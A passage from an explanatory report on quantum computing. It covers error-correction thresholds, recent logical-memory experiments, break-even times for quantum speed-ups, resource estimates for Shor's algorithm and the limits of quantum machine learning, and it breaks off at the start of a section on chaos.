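| Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Diagnosis |
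|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No flip |
| Differ | Agree | Qubit 1 flipped |
| Differ | Differ | Qubit 2 flipped |
| Agree | Differ | Qubit 3 flipped |

Both terms of the superposition give the same parities, so the checks locate the flip without revealing anything about α or β.

Most real errors are small disturbances rather than complete flips. They leave the qubits in a superposition of "no flip" and "flip", with a small amplitude for the flip. Measuring the parities turns this superposition into either no flip or a complete flip, which the computer can undo.

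Noise can also change the sign between the two terms, turning α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The three-qubit code cannot detect this error. Hadamard gates convert sign errors into flips, so a full code adds a second set of parity checks to detect them in that form.

### The threshold

The three-qubit code fails when at least two qubits flip. If each flips with probability *p*, this happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million when *p* is 0.1%. That calculation assumes perfect checks, but every check uses gates and spare qubits that can also fail. A larger code therefore corrects more errors but also has more of them.

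Which effect wins depends on the physical error rate. Below a certain threshold, enlarging the code reduces the logical error rate, meaning the error rate of the protected qubit. Above it, as the guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains, encoding defeats its own purpose. Below the threshold the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p*ₜₕ is the threshold and *d* is the code's distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the data without setting off any check. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Raising the distance by two divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*, which engineers call the suppression factor.

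The most studied code is the surface code, which needs connections only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) estimates its error threshold at about 0.7–0.8%, based on simulations.

### Logical memories on Willow and Helios

Google's team used the surface code on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. They stored one logical qubit at distance 7 in 49 data qubits, with 48 more to check for errors and four to deal with qubits that had left their two working states. The chance of losing the stored information was 0.143% in each 1.1-microsecond cycle of checks. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 119 for the best physical qubit on the chip.

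The suppression factor was only 2.14. If it stayed constant, an error rate of one in ten billion would require a distance of 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. About once an hour, a burst of errors also struck around 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and Google's team could not explain these bursts.

In October 2026 Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported much lower error rates on Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. They tested three sizes of a different code, the colour code:

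| Distance | Data qubits | Qubits including checks | Logical errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 5 |

The last figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be between three and nine per million cycles. The suppression factor of about 12 is better established. Willow's best figure has improved since the 2024 paper, to 772 errors per million cycles, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

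Neither experiment computed anything useful. Each prepared a known state, kept it for a while and checked whether it had survived. Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of logical two-qubit operations, and measured about seven errors per 100,000 operations at distance 5, compared with about 95 per 100,000 without encoding. But these were all Clifford operations, a restricted set, including the Hadamard gate, that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. The team worked out the corrections after the runs had finished, whereas a full computation would need many of them while it was still running.

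Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). If the measured trend continued, the error rate would fall to roughly that level at distance 19, which needs 271 data qubits per logical qubit. Data qubits would then take up most of the 30,000, leaving few for the checks. The projection also assumes that the suppression factor holds far beyond the sizes tested. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the result impressive but said it remained to be seen whether the error rates would stay as low in more complex operations.

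Other groups have made more progress on operations. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes a 107-qubit chip that carried out a complete set of Clifford operations on surface-code qubits without discarding any runs. A Harvard-led team combined the main elements of an error-corrected computer in a system of 448 atoms, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025).

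### Why logical operations are slow

Parity checks can give wrong results, so the computer has to repeat them. In the standard surface-code design, a logical operation takes about as many rounds of checks as the code's distance. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) assumes 25 rounds of 1.1 microseconds each, or about 28 microseconds per logical operation.

Operations outside the Clifford set take longer, but quantum advantage is impossible without them. The usual example is the T gate, which turns the phase of |1⟩ by an eighth of a circle. Most practical codes have no simple way to apply it directly. Instead, the computer prepares a "magic state" in a separate group of qubits, purifies it, and uses it up to perform the gate. The next step often depends on a measurement, so the computer must wait for an ordinary processor to work out which errors have occurred.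 *Impacts of Decoder Latency on a Utility-Scale Quantum Computer Architecture* (2025) identifies this reaction time as the main bottleneck in such designs.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one Toffoli gate would take 170 microseconds on an error-corrected quantum computer. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, so it can do the work of an ordinary AND gate. An ordinary chip performs an AND in well under a nanosecond, and it has billions of transistors working in parallel.

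Designs based on atoms or ions are slower still. The decoding times that Lavasani and colleagues report imply that a cycle on Helios takes several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) found that developers' planned logical clock speeds range from 10–100 operations a second for one company's atom-based design to 1–10 million for another company's superconducting circuits. Ordinary processors run at billions of cycles a second.

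### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Grover's algorithm reduces *M*² checks to about *M*. Let *c* be the time an ordinary processor needs for one check and *q* the time an error-corrected quantum computer needs. The ordinary search takes *M*²*c* and the quantum search takes *Mq*, so the quantum computer is faster only if *M* is greater than *q*/*c*. Its run must therefore last longer than

*q*²/*c*.

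If an ordinary check takes a nanosecond and a quantum check takes a millisecond, a quantum search breaks even after a million quantum checks, or about 17 minutes. But searches are easy to divide among ordinary processors. With *S* of them, the break-even time becomes *Sq*²/*c*, where *q* and *c* are the times for one quantum check and one ordinary check. For a million processors, that is about 32 years.

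Several quantum computers can share a search too. Against a million processors, a million quantum computers would bring the break-even time back to 17 minutes, but each would need thousands of physical qubits of its own. Faster gates help more than extra quantum computers because the break-even time is proportional to *q*², so a quantum computer 100 times slower reaches break-even 10,000 times later.

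Larger speed-ups change the picture completely. If the quantum computer reduces *M*³ or *M*⁴ checks to *M*, the same assumptions give these break-even times:

| Ordinary checks replaced by *M* quantum checks | Against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| *M*² | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| *M*³ | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| *M*⁴ | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

A millisecond is a generous allowance, since it is enough for only about six Toffoli gates at the speed Babbush and colleagues assumed. They took 100 gates as the least that any interesting check could need, so each check would take 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor. A quantum computer would then have to run for 2.4 hours to overtake one processor and 280 years to overtake a million. For simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, the times were 320 days and 880,000 years.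 They concluded that early error-corrected machines would gain nothing from quadratic speed-ups.

Later studies mostly agree. *Solving quadratic binary optimization problems using quantum SDP methods* (2025) found that, without parallel operation, one quantum optimisation method would need two-qubit gates that take less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to match ordinary consumer hardware. That is more than ten orders of magnitude faster than the fastest gates of any kind. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Bitcoin mining, a search of the type Grover's algorithm speeds up.

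The most favourable estimate comes from *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025), which considers quadratic to quartic speed-ups for a version of 3-SAT with eight variables per condition. It finds that a quantum computer with 73.9 million physical qubits could outperform ordinary processors running in parallel on problems with 179 variables, taking a few hours.

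### Sampling experiments

Quantum computers have come closest to outperforming ordinary ones at sampling. Experimenters choose a random circuit, run it many times on a quantum computer and collect the strings of bits that come out. To compete, an ordinary computer must produce strings with the same probabilities. The strings have no practical use, and *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) describes the task as a controlled benchmark rather than an application.

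On 30 July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment with 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes, and IBM's research director said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". These were logical qubits in a weaker sense than those on Willow or Helios, because the machine used 27 extra qubits to detect errors and discarded the runs in which it found any, instead of correcting them. Discarding runs becomes impractical as circuits grow, because fewer runs are free of detected errors.

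The circuit consisted of Clifford gates with 468 T gates added to make it hard to simulate. The team could measure the quality of the Clifford part directly, and they placed T gates only where the gates would not disturb the checks. This let them guarantee a minimum fidelity, a score that is 1 for a perfect state, without simulating the circuit.

In August Manabe and colleagues computed the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 graphics chips. IBM's qubits had formed an open line, and the calculation swept along it from end to end instead of forward in time. The experimenters responded by joining the ends into a ring. The current version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,389 samples from 64 qubits in 14.5 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Martiel and colleagues expected better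 simulation methods to reduce the time an ordinary computer would need.

That happened in November. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, used eight graphics chips to produce the same number of samples, with a fidelity of at least 0.908, in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. They attributed their success partly to the checks that made the experiment verifiable. T gates could be placed only where the checks would miss an error, and most such places were late in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the computation their method requires. They do not claim that every verifiable experiment has this weakness.

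Unstructured random circuits are harder to simulate but also harder to verify. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected a million samples from 61 qubits in 19 seconds and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a century. The estimated fidelity was only 0.0023. Such estimates depend on the best simulation method known at the time. In 2019, Google's team estimated that a classical computer would need 10,000 years to match its experiment, and later methods cut that to minutes.

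### How many qubits Shor's algorithm needs

The overhead that cancels out a quadratic speed-up hardly matters for factoring. McArdle and colleagues list a design that factors a 2,048-bit number with about three billion Toffoli gates, while the best ordinary method needs around 10³⁵ steps. The obstacle is the size of the machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By early 2026 the standard estimate for superconducting qubits on a flat grid was about a million qubits and a week.

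Three estimates from 2026 are much lower because they assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers atoms that lasers can move around, so that any two can interact. This allows codes whose blocks hold about 30 logical qubits for every 100 physical ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses the Pinnacle design, which needs superconducting chips with far more complicated wiring. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes superconducting circuits designed to suppress flips, leaving mainly sign errors to correct.

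| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 500,000 | Tens of minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
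| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | At most 30,000 | 1 hour |

Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin, uses shorter keys and can be broken with a smaller computation. The "10,000" in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper refers to the smallest such design, which would take much longer than ten days.

These figures are not directly comparable. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that flips never happen, and the atom estimate assumes a one-millisecond cycle, several times faster than in recent experiments. Every design also needs at least a hundred times as many qubits as Helios has. Laboratories have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but did not compute with them.

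Better codes and circuits account for much of the fall in estimated requirements since 2019, and AI systems now contribute to this work. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a Czech news report from October 2026, describes how researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra had language models design error-corrected circuits. On eight tasks, the combined qubit and time requirements fell by factors of about four to more than 9,100. A superintelligence could presumably reduce these requirements below today's estimates.

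### What the first error-corrected machines could run

Quantinuum (2026) expects its universal error-corrected computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that vendors' own roadmaps aim for about 200 logical qubits by 2029 and 1,000 or more in the early 2030s.

McArdle and colleagues collected estimates of what various computations would need on a superconducting machine with an error rate of 0.1% per physical operation:

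| Computation | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of a system of interacting spins | 100 | 87,000 | 2 seconds |
| Lowest energy of a molecule | 1,000 | 2.2 million | 8 hours |
| Pricing financial options | 10,000 | 29 million | 3.7 days |
| Simple fluid dynamics | 1,000–100,000 | 97 million | 18 billion years |
| Choosing an investment portfolio | 1 million | 17 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ years |

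Newer methods would shorten some of these times, the last one substantially. Others cover only part of the work, since a chemist might need to repeat the molecular calculation for hundreds of arrangements of the atoms. A machine with 200 logical qubits could run the spin simulation, which is useful to physicists, but not the other computations. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 1,400.

More logical qubits will help only if people know what to run on them. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) of Google's quantum group write that too few resources go to finding specific problem instances on which a quantum computer should beat ordinary ones, and to connecting those instances to practical uses.

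## Whether quantum computing would make machine learning more capable

Companies build today's most capable AI systems by machine learning, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until its output fits a large set of examples. If superintelligence also comes from this method, quantum computers could help by speeding it up or by finding patterns that ordinary computers miss. Eisert and Preskill (2025) judge in *Mind the gaps* that the potential for a useful quantum advantage in complete machine learning tasks "remains largely unknown".

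### What training a large model involves

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large matrices, which are tables of adjustable numbers called parameters, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word.

During training, the program compares these probabilities with the word that came next and calculates the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then works back through the layers to find the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new text. Training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips, according to *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover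 Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026). Running the finished model takes only the forward calculation, once for each new word.

Most of the computation in machine learning is matrix arithmetic, which seems to suit quantum computers well. A circuit on *n* qubits multiplies a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes by a matrix, so 30 qubits are enough to transform a list of about a billion numbers.

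### An algorithm for linear equations

In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, now known as HHL. Such a system has the form *Ax* = *b*, where the matrix *A* and the list *b* are known and the list *x* is wanted. Fitting a straight line to data, for example, comes down to solving such a system. A small case shows how the algorithm works:

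3*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1
*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ = 0

The matrix stretches the list (1, 1) to four times its length and the list (1, −1) to twice its length, without turning either. Mathematicians call such lists eigenvectors and the stretching factors eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 4 and the second by 2 undoes the matrix and gives ⅛(1, 1) + ¼(1, −1), or (⅜, −⅛), which solves both equations.

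HHL does the same with amplitudes:

1. It prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to *b*. This state is automatically a superposition of the eigenvectors, even if nobody knows what they are.
2. It simulates a quantum system whose motion follows from *A*. The phase of each eigenvector turns at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and a quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, writes the eigenvalue into a second group of qubits.
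3. It rotates an extra qubit so that the amplitude of 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue.
4. It reverses step 2 and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the other qubits hold the solution in their amplitudes. Otherwise the algorithm starts again.

For the two equations above, the final state is (3|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√10. Measuring it gives the first position with probability 9/10 and the second with probability 1/10, but does not reveal the minus sign.

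The number of steps for *N* equations is roughly proportional to

log *N* × *s*²κ²/ε,

where *s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row of the matrix, κ is the ratio of its largest stretching factor to its smallest (2 in the example), and ε is the permitted error. An ordinary computer needs at least *N* steps just to write down the solution. The speed-up in *N* is therefore exponential, but only if *s* and κ stay small as the system grows. If κ grows in proportion to *N*, the quantum algorithm loses its advantage.

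The formula also omits the time needed to load data and the hardware needed to load it faster. Preparing a quantum state from a million unrelated numbers takes about a million steps, unless the numbers are already stored in quantum random access memory (QRAM), which the computer can query in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that the ordinary processors needed to keep QRAM working could often solve the problem on their own.

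Reading the answer also takes many runs. By Holevo's theorem, each run on a 20-qubit state yields at most 20 bits, so recovering all million entries of a solution takes on the order of a million runs or more. HHL is useful for finding a single summary of the solution, such as the heat that part of an electrical network gives off. A trained model consists of its parameters, so training requires reading out all of them.

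### What quantum training would cost

Wolf and colleagues know of only one earlier work that shows, in theory, an exponential speed-up for the whole training process, proposed by Junyu Liu and colleagues in 2024. HHL handles only linear equations, but the gradient usually contains products of parameters, so Liu and colleagues treat each product as a new unknown. If the update rule for *u* contains *u*², then *u*² becomes an unknown with its own update rule, which contains *u*³, and so on until the method cuts the series off. The result is a very large linear system that describes every training step at once. A quantum computer can handle it because the number of operations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the system's size.

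The method works reliably only if errors shrink from one step to the next, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around the point where training starts. Wolf and colleagues call this an unnatural requirement for typical neural networks. Nearly all of the parameters must also be zero, because reading out many nonzero ones takes too long.

Wolf and colleagues granted these conditions and estimated when the quantum method would overtake an ordinary one for 100 training steps of an image-recognition network. They assumed at first that only 100 parameters were non-zero, however large the network:

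| Costs included | Parameters at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear system | About 1,000 | About 30 years |
| Also loading and readout | About a million | About 300 billion years |
| Also the gradient, compared with normal training | About 10²¹ | Over 3 trillion years |

Readout causes the jump in the second row, because recovering 100 parameters to within 1% takes about ten billion runs. In the third row, an ordinary computer first has to calculate a gradient for every parameter, so both methods take time proportional to the size of the network, and the quantum one can be faster only by a constant factor.

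The estimate assumes a slow ordinary processor and a very fast quantum computer, with a logical gate every ten nanoseconds. Replacing the ordinary processor with graphics chips would make the break-even network even larger. The quantum solver could be improved on, since it was chosen as the only one with a published estimate of this kind. According to the theoretical formulas, the solver that Liu and colleagues had in mind might need several hundred thousand times fewer steps, but the computation would still take hundreds of thousands of years.

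### How ordinary algorithms caught up

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It works from a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Because tastes follow a limited number of patterns, a few patterns can reproduce most of the table. If the table is stored in a suitable memory, the algorithm uses these patterns to output a product that a customer will probably like. It seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method, and readout was no obstacle because the shop needs only a single product.

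Two years later Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that removed the exponential advantage. Her algorithm had the same access to the data as the quantum one. The quantum algorithm's memory can quickly prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries in a row, and measuring that state picks an entry with probability proportional to its square. An ordinary computer can also pick entries with these probabilities quickly if it stores running totals of the squares. From a row with the entries 3 and 4, it picks the 4 with probability 16/25.

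Tang's algorithm samples rows and columns in this way, so it tends to find the ones that matter most. It works out the patterns from this small sample. The sample's size depends on the number of patterns and the accuracy required, but hardly at all on the number of customers. Other researchers then "dequantized" quantum algorithms for other tasks, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

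The quantum algorithms keep a smaller advantage. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues determined its worst-case size in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (October 2026), with a central proof that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered. If a matrix contains ρ² equally strong patterns, a quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries to the data and an ordinary one may need nearly ρ⁴. With 10,000 patterns, that is roughly 100 queries against 100 million. A fourth-power speed-up is large enough to outweigh the overhead of error correction, according to the break-even estimates of Babbush and colleagues.

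However, the hardest matrices in the proof have only about ρ⁴ entries, so the ordinary algorithm can read them all. Filling the quantum memory takes about as many steps, and Chakrabarti and colleagues do not count those steps for either algorithm. The speed-up therefore applies only when the data are already in the memory.

Dequantization works when a few patterns dominate a matrix, so it also does not apply to HHL in general. Many large matrices with few nonzero entries per row have about as many strong patterns as rows, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for these on ordinary computers. An algorithm that handled every such system would let ordinary computers quickly solve all the problems in BQP.

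### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Another approach uses a quantum circuit as the model. In a quantum neural network, the gates rotate qubits through adjustable angles, which are the model's parameters. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times to estimate the loss, and an ordinary computer adjusts the angles. These circuits became popular because they can be short enough to run on machines without error correction.

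The main difficulty in training quantum circuits appears even in a trivial task. Suppose each of *n* qubits starts in |0⟩, a gate rotates each through its own angle θ, and training should find the angles that bring every qubit back to 0. The obvious loss is 1 minus the probability that all the qubits read 0. For a single qubit that probability is cos²(θ/2), which averages ½ over random angles, so for *n* qubits the average is ½ⁿ, or about one in 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits. At a typical starting point, at least one qubit reads 1 in practically every run, whichever angle the program changes, so the results don't show which changes reduce the loss.

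A barren plateau is a loss landscape in which differences in loss shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so measuring them takes exponentially many runs. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, trace the problem to the size of the space the calculation takes place in. For n qubits, the loss measures the overlap between two vectors in a space of 4ⁿ dimensions, and two random vectors in so large a space almost always have an overlap close to zero.

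The problem disappears in the trivial task if the program's loss is the average probability of measuring 1 on a single qubit, because each angle then has a visible effect on the loss. But an ordinary computer can easily calculate this loss, one qubit at a time.

Cerezo and colleagues argue that many proposed remedies for barren plateaus have the drawback that an ordinary computer can simulate the resulting circuits. Researchers typically prove that a circuit has no barren plateau by showing that the part of the calculation that affects the loss stays within a small, known region of the space. An ordinary computer can then follow the calculation within that region. This held for every family of circuits they examined, including quantum convolutional networks, which resemble a type of neural network commonly used to recognise images. In some cases a quantum computer first had to measure the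 input state, but training could then continue without it.

The argument rests on a survey of cases, and Cerezo and colleagues list several ways around it:

- Circuits modelled on established quantum algorithms can avoid plateaus and still be hard to simulate. Their own example relies on cryptography and is highly contrived.
- A good initial guess might place training in a favourable part of the landscape that no proof covers.
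- A simulation that takes polynomial time can still be too slow in practice.
- An ordinary computer may be able to train a circuit whose output only a quantum computer can sample.

Later work has not found a practical circuit that clearly escapes the problem. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) confirms that a circuit without a plateau is not necessarily easy to simulate, but ordinary computers can simulate all of its plateau-free examples.

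Khatri, Zohren and Matos (2026), in *Stacking the Deck*, designed circuits that become harder to simulate with each added layer. In their analysis, each layer multiplies the computation needed for the best known simulation by *k*², where *k* is a number fixed by the design. Each layer also lowers the guaranteed minimum variance of the loss by a factor of *k*³, so the quantum computer may need *k*³ times as many runs to detect any slope in the loss. Real circuits may have higher variance than this minimum, but the guarantee is too weak to establish a quantum advantage.

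### Learning tasks with a proven advantage

Quantum computers do learn some things faster, if a common assumption of cryptography holds. Take the powers of 3 and keep only the remainders after division by 7:

| Power of 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Label | A | A | A | B | B | B |

A learner sees only the remainders and their labels. For remainders 1 to 6, the labels are B, A, A, B, B, A, with no obvious pattern. If the divisor is a prime number with hundreds of digits, no known method on an ordinary computer can find the pattern in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can use a version of Shor's algorithm to recover the power behind each remainder, called its discrete logarithm. When the remainders are arranged by power, one dividing line separates A from B.

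More examples would not help an ordinary computer learn the rule. It can already generate any number of correctly labelled examples by choosing powers and calculating the remainders, so if it could learn the rule from them, it could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume to be hard. But there is no reason to expect discrete logarithms in texts or photographs, and Eisert and Preskill call such models highly contrived.

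The evidence is stronger when the data are quantum states, for example from a physics experiment. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, note that researchers have proved and demonstrated exponential advantages for such data. These results do not apply to ordinary data, which includes text, images and almost everything else on the internet.

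Huang and colleagues studied models that generate strings of bits. An ordinary computer can efficiently learn the settings of the models' circuits from example strings, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, only a quantum computer can then generate new strings for the hardest inputs. They ran such a model on 68 superconducting qubits and estimated that it outperformed current ordinary models despite noise. The patterns in the strings came from quantum circuits, so the experiment does not show that a quantum model would be better at writing text.

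The strongest result on ordinary data concerns memory. HHL and Grover's algorithm both need to query their data in superposition, and Zhao and colleagues found a way to do this without storing the data. Suppose a table assigns 0 or 1 to each of a million inputs, and the computer receives 100 million random entries one at a time. If an entry's value is 1, the computer rotates the phase of that input by 1.8°. It then discards the entry. Each input comes up 100 times on average, so the phase of every input with the value 1 turns by 180° on average, which gives it a minus sign. The result approximates the query in the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm and takes a register of only 20 qubits.

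A quantum computer can provably use exponentially less memory than any ordinary computer processing the same stream of data entries when sorting items into two classes, reducing data to their main direction of variation, or solving linear equations. The proof assumes sparse, well-behaved data but relies on no conjecture about which problems are hard. Simulations with film reviews and genetic data suggest that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace memories 10,000 to a million times larger.

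Even if 60 qubits could replace a million times as many numbers in ordinary memory, that would be about 60 million numbers, which fit into half a gigabyte. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory for the data takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. The quantum computer must also process at least about as many data entries as the problem has dimensions. A problem too large for a memory of 10¹⁵ numbers, roughly what a leading supercomputer holds, would therefore take 32 years at a million entries a second, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could shorten this.

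Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, adds that the qubits must keep their state while the whole stream arrives, and that new data must be able to control a calculation already in progress. To compare DNA sequences, he tried a version that prepares the circuits in advance, but it gives up the guaranteed memory advantage and its circuits were still too deep for current machines.

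The method looks most useful where data arrive faster than anyone can store them. According to Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*, a Russian news report, Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example, but warned that many AI tasks could not be moved to quantum computers.

### Language models in 2026

The physicist Lu Zhaoyang, whose September 2026 talk in Shanghai was reported by ChinaTechNews, also said that no accepted quantum algorithm could speed up the training of modern language models.

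Liu and colleagues' proposal is the best theoretical evidence against Lu's view, and Eisert and Preskill mention it as a positive sign. The resource requirements that Wolf and colleagues published two months after Lu's talk support him. There are many other suggestions, but they are mostly proposals. For example, *Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms* (2025) matches quantum methods to stages from choosing a network's design to fine-tuning it.

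An experiment in May 2026 looked like a counterexample. Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* describes how researchers improved a widely used language model. Infobae's *Una IA más inteligente y eficiente es posible con este modelo* (2026) reports that Multiverse Computing added small quantum circuits with 6,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, fell by 1.4%. The original model said that only Saturn has rings, while the new one correctly said that all the giant planets do.

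24tv.ua's *Новую модель ИИ обучили с помощью квантового компьютера* quotes the study's first author, Borja Aizpurua, as saying that his team trains the added circuits on an ordinary computer and then runs them on IBM's chip. The quantum computer therefore did not do the training, despite the headlines. An ordinary computer that can train circuits of this size can also run them. The study reports a gain over the unmodified model, but a test of the quantum part would compare the circuits with 6,000 ordinary parameters trained in the same way.

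In September the same company, Multiverse Computing, released a coding model, which it described in *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*. Some of the model's training data came from a hybrid language model that ran partly on a quantum chip. The release shows that such data can be used in training, though the announcement is the company's own. It gives no evidence about speed, and neither project contradicts Lu.

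### Quantum computers as a source of training data

*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that quantum computers will first make a practical difference to AI by producing data about molecules and materials. Ordinary AI models already predict many of their properties, but they have few reliable examples to learn from when electrons interact strongly, which is where quantum computers could help most.

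This division of labour avoids most of the obstacles described above, because the quantum computer takes in a short description of a molecule and outputs a few numbers, while an ordinary model does the learning. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* explains that learning could work because physical properties often change smoothly as conditions change. A model trained on a molecule's energy at 20 distances between two atoms can therefore estimate it at the distances in between. The model could then make millions of predictions without a quantum computer. If the method works, a superintelligence could use it to search for drugs or superconductors more effectively.

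The first practical limit is the number of training examples a quantum computer can produce. McArdle and colleagues list eight hours per run for calculating a molecule's lowest energy, so a single machine would need 11 months for a thousand molecules. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet established a large-scale quantum advantage at the accuracy chemists need.

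Some quantum behaviour may be impossible for ordinary computers to learn from examples. The essay on Quantum Frontiers considers measurable properties that depend on many independent settings, and that a quantum computer can calculate efficiently but an ordinary computer cannot for typical settings. Even with training data, no ordinary model of practical size may be able to predict such a property, much as extra examples do not help with discrete logarithms. An AI system would then need a quantum computer for each prediction. The essay sets aside the random strings from sampling experiments because they have no pattern to learn.

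The essay cites one demonstration, in which Google measured how a disturbance spreads through random quantum circuits. Researchers don't yet know whether natural materials have properties of this kind.

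## Chaos and the limit on how far ahead anyone can predict

An AI model can estimate a molecule's energy at distances between its training examples because the energy changes smoothly as the atoms move apart. Many other systems are harder to predict from nearby examples. Two pinballs that start in almost the same place may soon be on opposite sides of the table, so one ball's path is a poor guide to the other's.

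### The prediction horizon

A system is deterministic if its present state fixes its future. Chaos is deterministic motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The average rate of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of a system start a small distance δ apart, after a time *t* they are about δ × e^(λ*t*) apart.

A forecast becomes useless when this gap reaches some size Δ that matters to the forecaster, such as the width of a disk on a pinball table. Setting δ × e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

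*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos* (2012) gives the same formula, with the size of the whole system as Δ.

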